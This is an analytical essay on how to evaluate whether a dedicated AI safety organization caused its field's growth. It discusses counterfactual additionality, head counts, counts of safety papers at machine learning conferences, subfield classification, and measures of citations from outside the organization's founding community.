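# Measuring whether a dedicated AI safety organization grew its field

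## What it means for an organization to grow a field

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. It covers many separate problems, from understanding what happens inside a model to preventing conflict between AI agents that serve different people. Some organizations exist to work on just one of these problems, because too few people do. Such an organization usually does its own research, but it also tries to bring other researchers to the problem, and its funders will want to know whether it succeeded. A rise in the number of researchers does not prove that it did, since the number might have risen anyway.

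According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, the number of people working full time on reducing the risks of advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand in 2025. The organization acknowledges that some of this growth was organic and that advanced language models produced a surge of interest in AI generally. But it credits much of the growth to active field-building, which means recruiting and training people and creating infrastructure for them, and it doubts that AI safety would have grown nearly as much without this work.

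Its main evidence is a survey by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work. Asya Bergal, a grantmaker there, reports that in 2023 about 60% of 329 respondents named a programme or organization that her team was funding when asked for the four main influences on their careers. This is suggestive, but it isn't enough to establish the claim. Everyone in the survey already worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, so the answers cannot show how many of them would have done so without those programmes and organizations. The team also ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants, and 80,000 Hours, one of its larger grantees, appeared in a fifth of the answers.

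### The terms

A field is the people, groups and publications that work on a stated problem, with a written rule for what counts as part of it. The James Irvine Foundation's *The Strong Field Framework* (2009), a guide for funders, defines a field more loosely, as a community with a common goal and common approaches. But it says the success of any assessment depends on where the field's boundary is drawn, and it advises drawing it as narrowly as the field's natural limits allow. It rejects "foster care" as too broad because people in it disagree about both goals and approaches. "AI safety" is probably too broad by the same standard.

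The rule for what counts as part of the field affects the numbers a good deal. 80,000 Hours puts the whole field at over a thousand people in 2025 and, in the same article, counts nearly a thousand former students of one course provider, BlueDot Impact, in full-time AI safety roles. Unless nearly everyone in the field took a BlueDot course, the two figures use different rules or rather different dates. The head count is based on estimates by Stephen McAleese. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* included organizations that turned up in a search and that either focus on the safety of very advanced AI or contribute significantly to it. A reader objected that dozens more organizations do at least some of this work. McAleese and the reader define the field differently, so neither is wrong.

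A dedicated organization is one founded to take responsibility for one neglected problem and to draw others to it. Its founding community consists of its staff, fellows, grantees, regular co-authors, and anyone else who counts as connected to it under a stated rule. Growth inside this community should be distinguished from growth outside it because the organization can simply pay for the former. An indicator is an observable quantity used as a sign of field growth. Four indicators are commonly used or could be: citations from outside the founding community, the jobs that alumni take, the appearance of the organization's concepts in AI developers' policies, and the founding of independent groups on the same problem.

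The background trend, meaning the growth that would have happened without the organization, can be very large. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, so a topic that only kept pace grew tenfold without any dedicated effort. The trend for a single problem may also be downward. *Whose Safety?* (2026) finds that agent foundations, the most theoretical part of AI safety, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, while the subject as a whole grew rapidly. The growth that 80,000 Hours describes is therefore very weak evidence about any particular problem within the field.

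The counterfactual is what would have happened if the organization had not existed. People often compare the field now with the field before the organization started, which is valid only if the field would not have changed otherwise.

### The effect as a difference

With these terms the effect of an organization on its field is easy to state:

effect = observed growth − counterfactual growth

An organization's contribution to its field's growth is the difference, at a given date, between the field's actual size and the size it would have been without the organization. The starting size is the same in both cases, so it cancels out.

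Economists who appraise public spending have long compared what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The Homes and Communities Agency's *Additionality Guide* (2014), written for British housing and local growth schemes, gives the example of an area where employment rises from 8,000 to 20,000 jobs over ten years but would have reached 15,000 without the scheme. The gross change is 12,000 jobs and the net effect is 5,000. If employment would instead have fallen to 5,000 without the scheme, the net effect would be 15,000 jobs, more than the whole observed increase. Similarly, a field's growth alone doesn't show how much an organization contributed, because without the organization the field might have grown just as much or might not have survived.

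Suppose 40 people work on a problem when a dedicated organization opens and 160 work on it five years later, but only 100 would have been working on it by then without the organization. Observed growth is 120 people, counterfactual growth is 60, and the organization's effect is the difference, 60 people.

But nobody ever observes the 100. The Homes and Communities Agency prefers that the appraiser build a specific picture of the world without the scheme, and regards it as second best to assume that some fraction of the results would have happened anyway. The BlueDot figures show how much the result can depend on such an assumption. 80,000 Hours reasons that even if the courses made each of those thousand alumni only about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot would be responsible for nearly 100 careers. The arithmetic is correct (1,000 minus 1,000/1.1 is about 91), but the 10% is an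 assumption that no one has measured. At 2% the answer would be about 20 careers, and at 50% it would be about 333.

The guide also warns that subtracting one total from another seldom works for small schemes, because their effects are too small to see in the totals. It recommends starting from a project's own outputs and making deductions from them instead. A dedicated organization may be an exception, because its field may start so small that a few dozen people visibly change the total. But in a field that small, a few dozen people can also come and go by chance.

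### Four results that look alike in a count

Suppose that the 60 in the invented case is exactly right. It may still contain four quite different things.

Twenty of the people do new work. Without the organization, they would have spent their careers outside AI safety, and nobody would have done the work in their place. Fifteen do accelerated work, because they would have come to the problem anyway, but not until year six or seven. Another fifteen do displaced work, having moved from other problems in AI safety, where no one replaced them. The last ten do relabelled work, which they were already doing and now describe in the organization's vocabulary.

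| Kind of work | Effect in year five | Effect in year seven | Work in AI safety that would not otherwise exist by year seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Accelerated | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Displaced | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Relabelled | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 45 | 20 |

Bringing people into a field sooner is a real but temporary effect. *The Additionality of Housing Supply Interventions* sets out the official British definition of additionality, which covers activity that happens earlier as well as activity that would not otherwise have happened. One grantmaker whom Bergal quotes would "probably" have ended up in AI governance anyway, but became useful much faster because of a grant and a fellowship early on. A head count measures this effect poorly, because the gain is one person until the date they would have arrived anyway and zero afterwards. Person-years measure it better. Fifteen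 people who each arrive two years early add thirty person-years of work, and those may be the years that matter if the work has a deadline.

Whether a move counts as displacement depends on which total is being measured. The fifteen who changed problems enlarged the field without enlarging AI safety as a whole. A dedicated organization may accept that, because it exists on the theory that its problem gets too little attention and others get enough. The theory could be right, but defending it requires an argument about the value of the work the fifteen left behind, which a count of the field can't provide. Displacement can also happen within the field. If a fellow takes a post that an equally good candidate would have filled, and that candidate leaves the field, the field has not grown.

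Subtracting the counterfactual does not remove the effect of relabelling. Without the organization, the ten would not have used the new vocabulary, so a count based on vocabulary would include them in the observed field but not in the counterfactual. Only the rule for what counts can fix this. If it goes by the substance of the work, the ten were in the field from the start. Researchers know the temptation to relabel well. The blog post *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology* considers what would happen if the word "nano" doomed a grant application. It first suggests that nothing would change, since scientists would relabel their work to suit the next fashion, but then backs away from that answer. Some caution is reasonable, because a new label can lead people to read each other and take on each other's questions, which changes the work over several years.

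### From a grant to a field that outlasts its founder

To know where to look for an effect, evaluators need an account of how the organization is supposed to produce it. Bridgespan's *Measurement, Evaluation, and Learning Guide for Field Catalysts* calls this account a theory of change and treats measurement as a way to test it. For a dedicated organization, the theory is roughly as follows. The organization makes grants, holds workshops, runs fellowships and publishes an agenda paper that sets out the problem's open questions. These activities produce outputs it can count itself, such as trained fellows and finished papers. People outside the founding community then have to respond by citing the papers, hiring the fellows or using the concepts, and some start groups with their own money. Eventually, the field can continue without the founder.

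Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, looked at a range of young fields and concluded that the obvious methods of growing a field (workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships, research centres) often work. The cases don't give a success rate, because Muehlhauser chose them partly for the quality of the available histories, and people tend not to write histories of fields that never took off. The cases also varied widely in how much of the growth came from deliberate building and how much from outside events.

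Bioethics, the case Muehlhauser studied most closely, shows how hard it is to separate an organization's effect on a field from other causes of growth. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics; by 1984, 84% of schools did. Philanthropists had helped pay for the field's two founding centres, the Hastings Center in 1969 and the Kennedy Institute of Ethics in 1971. Baker, a historian whom Muehlhauser quotes at length, points to the vacuum left when American organized medicine stopped making authoritative statements on ethics, rather than to the centres, so comparing 1972 with 1984 alone could give the centres too much credit. In Europe, where the same unsettling technologies arrived but medical societies kept control of the subject, bioethicists remained second-tier authorities.

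Both accounts may be true. If the field needed both the money and the vacuum, removing either one would leave no field, so by the formula each has an effect equal to all of the growth. Counterfactual effects can therefore add up to more than the total growth. An organization may have caused all of its field's growth in this sense even if three other parties also did.

This is one reason why evaluators of field-building often settle for asking whether an organization contributed to a change, rather than attribution, which asks how much of the change it caused. Nothmann, Farnham and colleagues (2026) favour this approach in *Evaluating Field-Level Progress Toward Systems Change*, after reviewing four evaluations. In the largest, the Heising-Simons Foundation had spent about $107 million on early mathematics education between 2011 and 2023. Papers on the subject in prominent journals rose from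 50 in the five years before 2012 to 304 in 2018–2022, while the fourth-grade scores that the foundation ultimately cared about stayed flat or fell. Nothmann and colleagues reasonably treat the papers as an intermediate outcome. But researchers from a network that the foundation had launched counted the papers, and the evaluation gives no figure for how much those journals grew in general, so the second term of the formula is missing.

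The last stage of growing a field is making it self-sustaining, which Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment define as being able to attract money and expertise without relying on a particular small group of people or funders. Their core signs are consistent funding from diverse sources, many research groups that regularly seek it, and a clear identity. Of the ten technology fields whose histories they examined, eight had become self-sustaining. The median time was 18 years, and the range was 5 to 63. Snodin cautions that the sample leans towards large fields and may not generalize, and it covers technologies rather than safety problems. Still, a five-year-old organization should not expect its field to be self-sustaining yet, and nobody should count the organization as a failure if it isn't. Whether the organization itself survives is also a poor guide to whether its field can sustain itself. The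 Student Experience Research Network, one of the four cases in Nothmann and colleagues, closed in 2023 because its field's needs had changed. It left $3.3 million in closing grants, so it will take longer to learn whether the field can do without it.

The four indicators appear at different points along this chain. Alumni jobs come first, often within months of a fellowship's end, and outside citations follow an agenda paper by a year or more. Adoption of concepts in developers' policies usually takes longer because it depends on decisions the organization does not control. Independent groups with their own funding come last and are closest to what Snodin and Kinniment describe. The early indicators can be measured sooner, but an organization can easily influence them with its own money. By the time the late ones appear, many other causes have had years to act. In *A Genealogy of AI Safety*,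 a dataset of 18 research directions from 2005 to June 2026, money and research attention tend to follow one another by years. Some directions fade out and a few merge into the mainstream, but a count based on the direction's name may show the same decline in both cases.

### Why evidence from training programmes transfers only in part

Most of the published evidence concerns programmes that train people for AI safety in general. MATS, a research fellowship, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, and in 2026 its applicants could choose among five tracks, from empirical research to policy. It aims to bring capable people into AI safety, whichever problem they choose. A dedicated organization wants people to work on one particular problem, and has to persuade others that the problem deserves their effort. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, whom Bergal interviewed,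 sees MATS and Redwood as following two philosophies of how to get more safety research done, and thinks it very unclear which is better.

Some of the evidence also applies to dedicated organizations, because they too run or fund fellowships, and what a fellowship does for a person's skills and contacts probably does not depend much on who pays for it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, for example, describes a fellowship that the foundation funded and others largely ran. The evidence has the same weaknesses when applied this way. MATS warns that its alumni survey leans towards engaged and successful alumni, and that their view of what the programme did for them is not a controlled estimate.

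A dedicated organization should count its gains differently from a general programme. When a researcher leaves interpretability for a neglected problem, the organization dedicated to that problem records a gain, but a general programme should not. Evidence about careers also doesn't show whether a dedicated organization's agenda paper changed what people with no connection to it work on, which may be the larger part of what the organization does. MATS had some 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort and took about 120, and the careers of those who did not get in give some idea of what would have happened without the fellowship. A dedicated organization has only one field, so the nearest substitute is to compare that field's growth with the growth of similar fields that had no such organization, a method known as difference-in-differences.

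## Counting a field and how fast it grows

To compare a field's growth with anything else, an evaluator needs the field's size on at least two dates. Some people have measured AI safety by listing its organizations and estimating how many people work at each. Others have collected research papers and picked out the ones about safety. By head count, technical AI safety seems to have grown more slowly than AI as a whole, but by number of papers it has grown much faster.

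### Listing organizations

McAleese's 2025 analysis is a head count. He found organizations through Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, and visited their websites. For each one he recorded the founding year, a category and an estimate of its full-time equivalents (FTEs), where two half-time researchers make one FTE. He worked from team pages, LinkedIn and published research, and he calls the final figures intuitive guesses. The technical list has 70 organizations and about 600 active FTEs. A list for governance, policy and advocacy adds about 500, for a total of about 1,100.

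In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), McAleese estimated 400. Going from 400 to 1,100 in three years is growth of about 40% a year, but some of that is probably due to better searching. An early version of the 2025 tables lists 489 non-technical FTEs. Of these, 294 work at organizations that already existed in 2022, when he counted only 100 non-technical FTEs in total. Those organizations have no doubt hired since, but McAleese also says his new list includes more organizations than the old one.

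The obvious remedy is to apply the new list to both dates. McAleese did this too, but he didn't know how many people each organization had employed in the past, so he gave it its present staff in every year since its founding. He therefore counts 30 technical safety researchers at Google DeepMind in every year since 2010. His model puts about 50 people in the field in 2015, but a reader who had been around at the time would have guessed 30 at most, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. Overcounting the past makes growth look slower, so his estimate of 21% a year for technical staff is probably too low. The same shortcut would be a bad mistake in evaluating a dedicated organization. If it opened with three people and now employs fifteen, the table would show fifteen from the first day and no growth. Archived copies of its team page would give better figures.

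Other readers found errors in both directions. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, put its technical staff at about 18, where the list had 10. He also objected that the total counts only people at AI safety organizations, so it leaves out academics who work on safety full time elsewhere. McAleese accepted this. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed FTEs belonged on the list. Mistakes like these may roughly cancel in a total of 1,100, but they would badly distort the count for a small field. The early tables give multi-agent alignment two rows and 11 FTEs, and omit the Cooperative AI Foundation.

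McAleese also gives a figure that is easy to collect, the number of researchers who have given themselves the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar. He found 45 in 2022, and by 2025 there were more than 300. Because researchers choose the tag themselves, the count includes any who only relabelled their existing work.

### Classifying papers

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) counts papers instead of people. The researchers collected all 55,794 main-conference papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and put the paper into one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The safety class covers risks from the most advanced models and from misalignment, where AI systems pursue goals that people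 did not intend. Each safety paper was then assigned to one of 17 subfields and scored for how central safety was to it. The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class.

| Year | Papers on safety | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
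| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The last row is incomplete because NeurIPS doesn't take place until December (NeurIPS, 2026). The 999 papers therefore come from two conferences, while the 744 come from three. The shares are safer to compare because they have been similar across the three conferences.

The reported rise in share, roughly 25-fold, depends on a count of just nine papers in 2019. If the model missed nine others that year, the true rise is about 12-fold. The rise since 2023, from 1.5% to 8.3%, is much harder to attribute to missed papers because it starts from a count of a hundred.

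*Whose Safety?*, a newer count published in November 2026, gives almost the same curve. It covers 69,290 papers at ten conferences and, after a second pass to confirm the first, puts safety at 0.5% in 2020, 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. The agreement suggests that the choice of conferences didn't distort the results much, but it is weaker support for the definition of safety. Both teams used models from the DeepSeek family and sorted papers into nearly the same four classes, so if the classes are wrong, both counts are wrong in the same way.

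### Where the boundary goes

To map who writes papers with whom, Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, first had to decide which papers were about safety or ethics. They searched 102,329 conference papers for 216 hand-picked keywords and had a language model check the hits. They counted 2,874 "pure" safety papers, which matched only safety keywords, or 2.8% of the total. *Whose Safety?* reports 3.1%. Because the two counts use different classes, the similar percentages don't show that the studies agree.

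Roytburg and Miller and *Whose Safety?* describe bodies of safety work that happen to be about the same size but are largely different. *Whose Safety?* matched 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, and its first pass put only 27.3% of them in safety, with 31.0% in reliability and 32.1% in general machine learning. Both definitions of safety are reasonable. Roytburg and Miller follow a broad tradition that includes making any model robust to unusual inputs, while *Whose Safety?* deliberately uses the narrower sense found in AI developers' own safety policies.

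The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research worldwide, uses a still broader definition. ETO's *How we define AI safety* defines safety research as work on ensuring that AI systems do their intended job with minimal adverse side effects in real-world conditions. ETO trained a classifier on this definition and applied it to a large collection of scholarly articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, while the three-conference study has 215 papers for 2019 to 2023. The 200-fold difference comes partly from the definition and partly from where each team looked, and the published totals don't show how much each contributes.

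Keyword searches can pick up irrelevant papers because safety words are also ordinary words. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two databases for AI papers containing forms of "safe", "robust" or "align". Adding 117 papers found by following references gave them 2,783 candidates. They kept 383 after dropping papers that weren't mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motivation or applied only to one narrow domain. The search alone would have given a count about seven times as large. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, refined their search terms until about 90% of a sample of results was relevant, and found strong growth since 2015, driven mostly by interpretability and explainable AI. But fuzzy systems and decision trees were among the most common techniques in their results, so they were hardly measuring the field that safety organizations set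 out to build.

The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a list of research on the safety of transformative AI, selects work by motive. One of its compilers would leave out work that would still happen if nobody were motivated by concern about transformative AI. This rule helps donors find research that depends on them, but it would be misleading in an evaluation of a dedicated organization. It would exclude people who reached the same problem for other reasons, and so make the field look more dependent on its founder than it is.

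The other rule selects papers by their citations. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started from about 350 papers, gathered roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's Claude models read the ones that were clearly about safety. The database now has close to 4,000 papers, and its author acknowledges that it is biased towards the starting set. If an evaluator started with a dedicated organization's own publications, only people who cited the organization could enter the field, and its influence would appear universal.

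The choice of venue can be just as much of a problem. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates how much of AI companies' published research concerns safety, but a reader pointed out that it had apparently missed a separate website where Anthropic posts much of its alignment work. The conference studies also leave out workshop papers, preprints, reports and forum posts, where a large part of safety research appears. They measure how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning, so their counts will rise if researchers move from forum posts to conference papers, even if nobody new has joined the field.

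### Counts and shares

By ETO's count, the number of safety articles, a measure of how much work people are doing on the problem, grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023. But safety's share of AI research, a measure of how much of the profession's attention the problem gets, was still only about 2% in 2023 because AI research as a whole was growing as well.

A subject's share of safety papers can fall even as its number of papers rises. *Whose Safety?* found only 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of the total to 0.6%, but that was a change from about 6 papers to about 8. The subject stayed roughly the same size while the rest of the field grew. An organization dedicated to agent foundations could fairly say that it had kept the subject alive, and a critic could fairly reply that it had missed the field's largest expansion.

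Safety's share of papers also gives a crude estimate of how much the field would have grown without field-building. If safety had kept its 2019 share of the three conferences, there would have been about 40 safety papers in 2026 instead of 999, so the expansion of the conferences explains very little of the rise. Attributing the rest to field-building assumes that safety would otherwise have grown at the same rate as machine learning as a whole, which is doubtful for a subject that includes training and testing chatbots. Comparing safety with matched topics would require a more plausible assumption.

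The denominator can also mislead by itself. Another reader of the study of AI companies observed that the companies leave most of their work on language model capabilities unpublished but readily publish work in the natural sciences. Google DeepMind does a lot of science, so safety makes up a smaller share of its publications than it would at a company that did the same amount of safety work and no science.

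### Small subfields

A dedicated organization usually works on a subfield much smaller than AI safety as a whole, and counts for small subfields are less reliable. The table compares some of these subfields in the two studies that use similar classes. Multi-agent safety concerns risks from AI systems interacting with each other. Control means limiting the damage an AI system could do even if it tried to evade its safeguards. AI welfare concerns whether AI systems have interests that matter morally.

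| Subfield | *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (three conferences, 2019–2026) | *Whose Safety?* (ten conferences, 2020–2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 19 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 37 |
| Control | 9 | 2 |
| AI welfare | 2 | 1 |

The extra year explains some of the differences, since 43% of the safety papers in the three-conference study are from 2026. It can't explain the difference in agent foundations, where the study with fewer years has more papers. *Whose Safety?* also applied a stricter test, dropping almost a third of the safety papers from its first pass because safety was only a side note. When its researchers repeated this test with a second model, the two models' labels matched on 85% of papers, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance.

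Even a low error rate can make a count this small unreliable. A model that wrongly labelled one paper in a thousand as multi-agent safety would add 56 papers to a set of 55,794, more than the 45 it found. For a subfield this small, it would be better for someone who knows the subject to read all 45 abstracts and a sample of the papers that the model put elsewhere. The researchers have published the model's reasoning for every safety paper, so checking the 45 would take an afternoon.

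The evaluator should then look in more places. Neither study covers AAMAS, the main conference on multi-agent systems, where someone working on cooperation between AI agents might well publish. Two papers on AI welfare in eight years are also too few to support any statement about growth, because a third would be a 50% increase.

### Who wrote the additional papers

For the three-conference study, the researchers also searched the papers' full texts for a list of safety organizations, programmes and funders, and used a language model to check whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a listed organization or funder behind them. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, not counting another 45 papers whose titles had changed and which the researchers could not retrieve. The total rose by 945, and the number with a listed backer rose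 by 145. Papers without a listed backer accounted for the other 800, about 85% of the increase.

One of McAleese's readers noted that the head count's growth of 21% a year was slow by the standards of AI, where the number of machine learning papers had roughly doubled every two years, or grown by about 41% a year. But McAleese counts people at safety organizations, and most of the new safety papers come from people who don't work at one, which largely explains why the head count and the paper count conflict.

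The 85% is fairly robust to missed affiliations. The researchers estimate that they overlooked about 10%, and correcting for this in 2026 would raise the 150 to 167 and lower the outside share of the increase to about 83%. The composition of the list matters more, because it includes AI companies and Mila, a large research institute in Montreal, so the listed papers are not all products of field-building in the usual sense. Across all years, Google DeepMind appears on 107 of the papers, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) is in the acknowledgements of 120. Conversely, a professor who took up safety after attending a workshop or reading an agenda paper counts as an outsider if their own paper doesn't mention the organization responsible.

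Safety organizations wrote 15% of the additional papers, but that doesn't show how much of the growth they caused. The same figures could arise in two very different ways. If the organizations made the problems respectable, published methods that others could build on and sent their alumni to universities, then many of the 800 outside papers would not exist without them, and the falling share of insiders is a sign that the field is becoming self-sustaining. If instead chatbots became a huge industry, a trend the organizations did little to create, and thousands of researchers went looking for problems with them, then most of the 800 papers would exist anyway. So might some of the 145 papers from the organizations, since their authors could have found other funding.

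The share rose most steeply between 2023 and 2024, soon after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. But AI safety also became an institutional force in 2023, according to accounts cited in *Whose Safety?*, and safety organizations had some part in that. The timing therefore doesn't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the organizations.

The papers' subjects are a little more informative. Interpretability, alignment training, adversarial robustness and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) make up 73% of the safety papers at the three conferences. Most of this work is useful to any company that sells a chatbot. Nine papers are about control, which safety organizations care about a good deal. This is some evidence that the wider trend explains much of the growth, but it isn't strong, because safety organizations may publish their work on control elsewhere.

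Some of the growth may also be relabelling. In *You should go to ML conferences*, a safety researcher judged about a third of the best-paper awards at ICML relevant to safety or alignment, and wrote that safety concerns were part of the motivation for hundreds of papers. Researchers can easily add a safety motivation to a paper they were going to write anyway. The three-conference study partly guards against this by scoring how central safety is to each paper, but it doesn't measure how good the papers are or how much they reduce any risk. The researchers considered scoring relevance to existential risk and found that language models judged it poorly. The creator of the citation-based database, who had Claude read thousands of papers, thinks most of them are not substantive.

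The three-conference study infers from the growth outside the listed organizations that future efforts should focus on improving the work of existing researchers, not only on adding papers and people. This may be good advice, but it doesn't follow from the figures. If field-building brings in the outsiders, doing less of it would eventually reduce their number. To find out whether it does, we would need to know why the people who wrote those 800 papers took up the subject, and the papers' reference lists are a reasonable place to start.

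## Citations from outside the founding community

If a researcher with no connection to an organization cites its agenda paper, the organization has probably reached someone it did not pay. The outside citation share is the percentage of papers citing the organization's work whose authors all come from outside its founding community. The three-conference study instead counted papers with no listed safety organization behind them. That count doesn't measure the organization's reach, because the people who wrote those papers may never have heard of it.

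### Computing the share

The evaluator first chooses the organization's core papers, perhaps five or ten that set out its problem and main ideas. It is best to choose them before looking at citation counts, since a list of the organization's most cited papers would leave out its failures.

The next step is to collect every paper that cites at least one core paper, with its date. A preprint and its published version count as one paper, and a paper that cites several core papers counts only once. Riedel and Deibel, who compiled the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, divided each paper's citations equally among the organizations behind it. Their tool for reading Google Scholar gave only totals, not dates, so their figures can't show whether interest in an organization was rising or falling.

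The evaluator then marks each citing author as inside or outside under a written rule, going by the ties that existed when the citing paper appeared. One inside author makes the whole paper inside, just as one shared author is enough to make a self-citation. For each year:

outside share = outside citing papers ÷ all citing papers

The numbers in this example are invented:

| Year | Citing papers | Outside papers | Outside share |
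|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 3 | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| 5 | 120 | 48 | 40% |

Annual citations rose sixfold, but 64 of the 100 additional citing papers came from inside the founding community, and the outside share fell by a third. Four times as many outsiders' papers cited the work in year five as in year one, so outside interest also grew, but more slowly than the community did. The outside share can also rise without any new outside interest, as it would if the organization's staff stopped publishing.

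The evaluator should therefore report the number of outside papers along with the share, and compare that number with the background trend. Safety papers at the three leading conferences increased about sevenfold between 2023 and 2025. A core paper whose outside citations quadrupled in those two years would have lagged behind that growth, although a comparison with similar fields would be a better test.

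### Who counts as outside

Under the simplest rule, an author is an outsider if they have no affiliation with the organization. Anyone can check affiliations on the first page of a paper, but the rule counts grantees, former staff and regular co-authors who work elsewhere as outsiders. Databases also have gaps, and ETO notes that some articles in its collection lack even the country of their authors' affiliations.

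A second rule requires that the citing authors and the organization have no funder in common. This excludes many grantees, who can be identified from their papers' acknowledgements, but it can also exclude too many other people. Coefficient Giving funds so much of AI safety that two groups that have never met would often count as insiders to each other. For most purposes, excluding people the organization itself funds is enough. The broader rule makes sense if the question is whether the field would survive losing its main funder.

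The third rule uses distance in the co-authorship network. Someone who has written a paper with a member of staff is one step away, that person's other co-authors are two steps away, and so on. The distance between two papers is the length of the shortest path between any author of one and any author of the other, as in *The x-index* (2021). The evaluator might require outsiders to be at least three steps away.

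Wallace, Larivière and Gingras (2011), in *A small world of citations?*, sorted references in eight specialties into self-citations, citations of recent co-authors, citations of those co-authors' co-authors, and everything else. About 20% of references in the natural sciences were self-citations, so some inside citation is normal. Proximity also influences citation beyond self-citation. Schulz, Uzzi and colleagues (2018), in *A network-based citation indicator of scientific performance*, found that papers citing an author were on average 2.5 steps away, while papers in general were 5.7 steps away.

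People who write together usually work on the same subject and have good reason to cite each other, so close citation should not be read as favouritism. Wallace and colleagues warn against treating it as a sign of a "citation cartel". In a field of forty people, anyone who does serious work on the problem will soon be within two co-authorship steps of the founder. A strict distance rule would then exclude the people the organization most wanted to attract and keep those who cited it once in passing.

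The distance rule also needs two limits. It should leave out papers with very long author lists, such as reports on new AI models, because they connect people who may never have spoken. When Wallace and colleagues kept only papers with five authors or fewer, the proportion of distant citations went up. Old ties should also expire. *Evolution of interdependent co-authorship and citation networks* (2019) reports that when two authors cited each other or wrote together again, they did so within five years in over 95% of cases. Five years is therefore a defensible limit, though Wallace and colleagues used two.

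Schulz and colleagues object to any discounting of nearby citations, because good work can improve an author's position in the network and building connections is part of how ideas spread. The objection is particularly strong for a dedicated organization. Suppose a stranger reads the agenda paper, cites it, comes to a workshop and then writes a paper with a member of staff. The organization has done what it set out to do, but its share of outside citations falls. One remedy is to record each person's status when they first cited the organization and to show separately how many early outsiders later became insiders.

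### When an alumnus joins an AI company

Whether alumni count as insiders can reverse the result. In the invented example, former fellows counted as insiders. Suppose five of the inside papers in year three and 24 in year five were inside only because one author was a former fellow who now worked at an AI company.

| Year | Outside share, alumni inside | Outside share, alumni outside |
|---|---|---|
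| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 5 | 40% | 60% |

The decline disappears if we count alumni as outsiders. One reason to count them this way is that the company now pays for the work and could tell them to do something else. But the organization paid them to learn its ideas, so their citations are poor evidence that strangers would find the ideas persuasive.

Giving alumni their own column is probably the best solution. Year five then has 48 outside papers, 24 alumni papers and 48 inside papers, and readers can combine the categories as they choose. Papers by an alumnus's new colleagues deserve a closer look, because a colleague who takes up the problem without any earlier tie to the organization is an outsider, but the distance rule would count that colleague as an insider after one joint paper.

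### Who writes with whom

Evaluators can also study co-authorship itself. Roytburg and Miller did this in December 2025 to measure the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, which deals with harms such as bias and discrimination. Their dataset of 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors consisted of the 2,874 purely safety papers, 2,959 purely ethics papers, and 609 mixed papers that matched keywords of both kinds. They labelled each author by combining the scores of all that author's papers, then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

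They focused mainly on homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics. To see whether chance could explain this, they compared the network with two randomized versions of it (null models). One kept the collaborations but shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. The other kept each author's number of collaborators but changed who the collaborators were. The real network had significantly more homophily than either.

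This comparison is flawed, however, because a joint paper contributes to the labels of all its authors and so makes those labels more alike. A purely safety author and a purely ethics author cannot have co-written any paper in the dataset, because that paper would have made at least one of them mixed. The 83.1% is therefore partly a product of the labelling. The null model doesn't correct for this, because shuffling the labels breaks the connection between labels and papers. Labelling each author by their other papers would have been fairer.

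Roytburg and Miller also looked at bridging, the links between the two sides. In their abstract, they attribute more than 85% of bridging connections to 5% of papers, but their detailed results rank authors. The 5% of authors with the most collaborators lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller interpret this as a dangerous dependence on a few people, but the figure was 86.4% with shuffled labels and 77.0% with randomized collaborators. Almost any two groups in this network would depend on the same well-connected people, so we learn little from the result about safety and ethics in particular.

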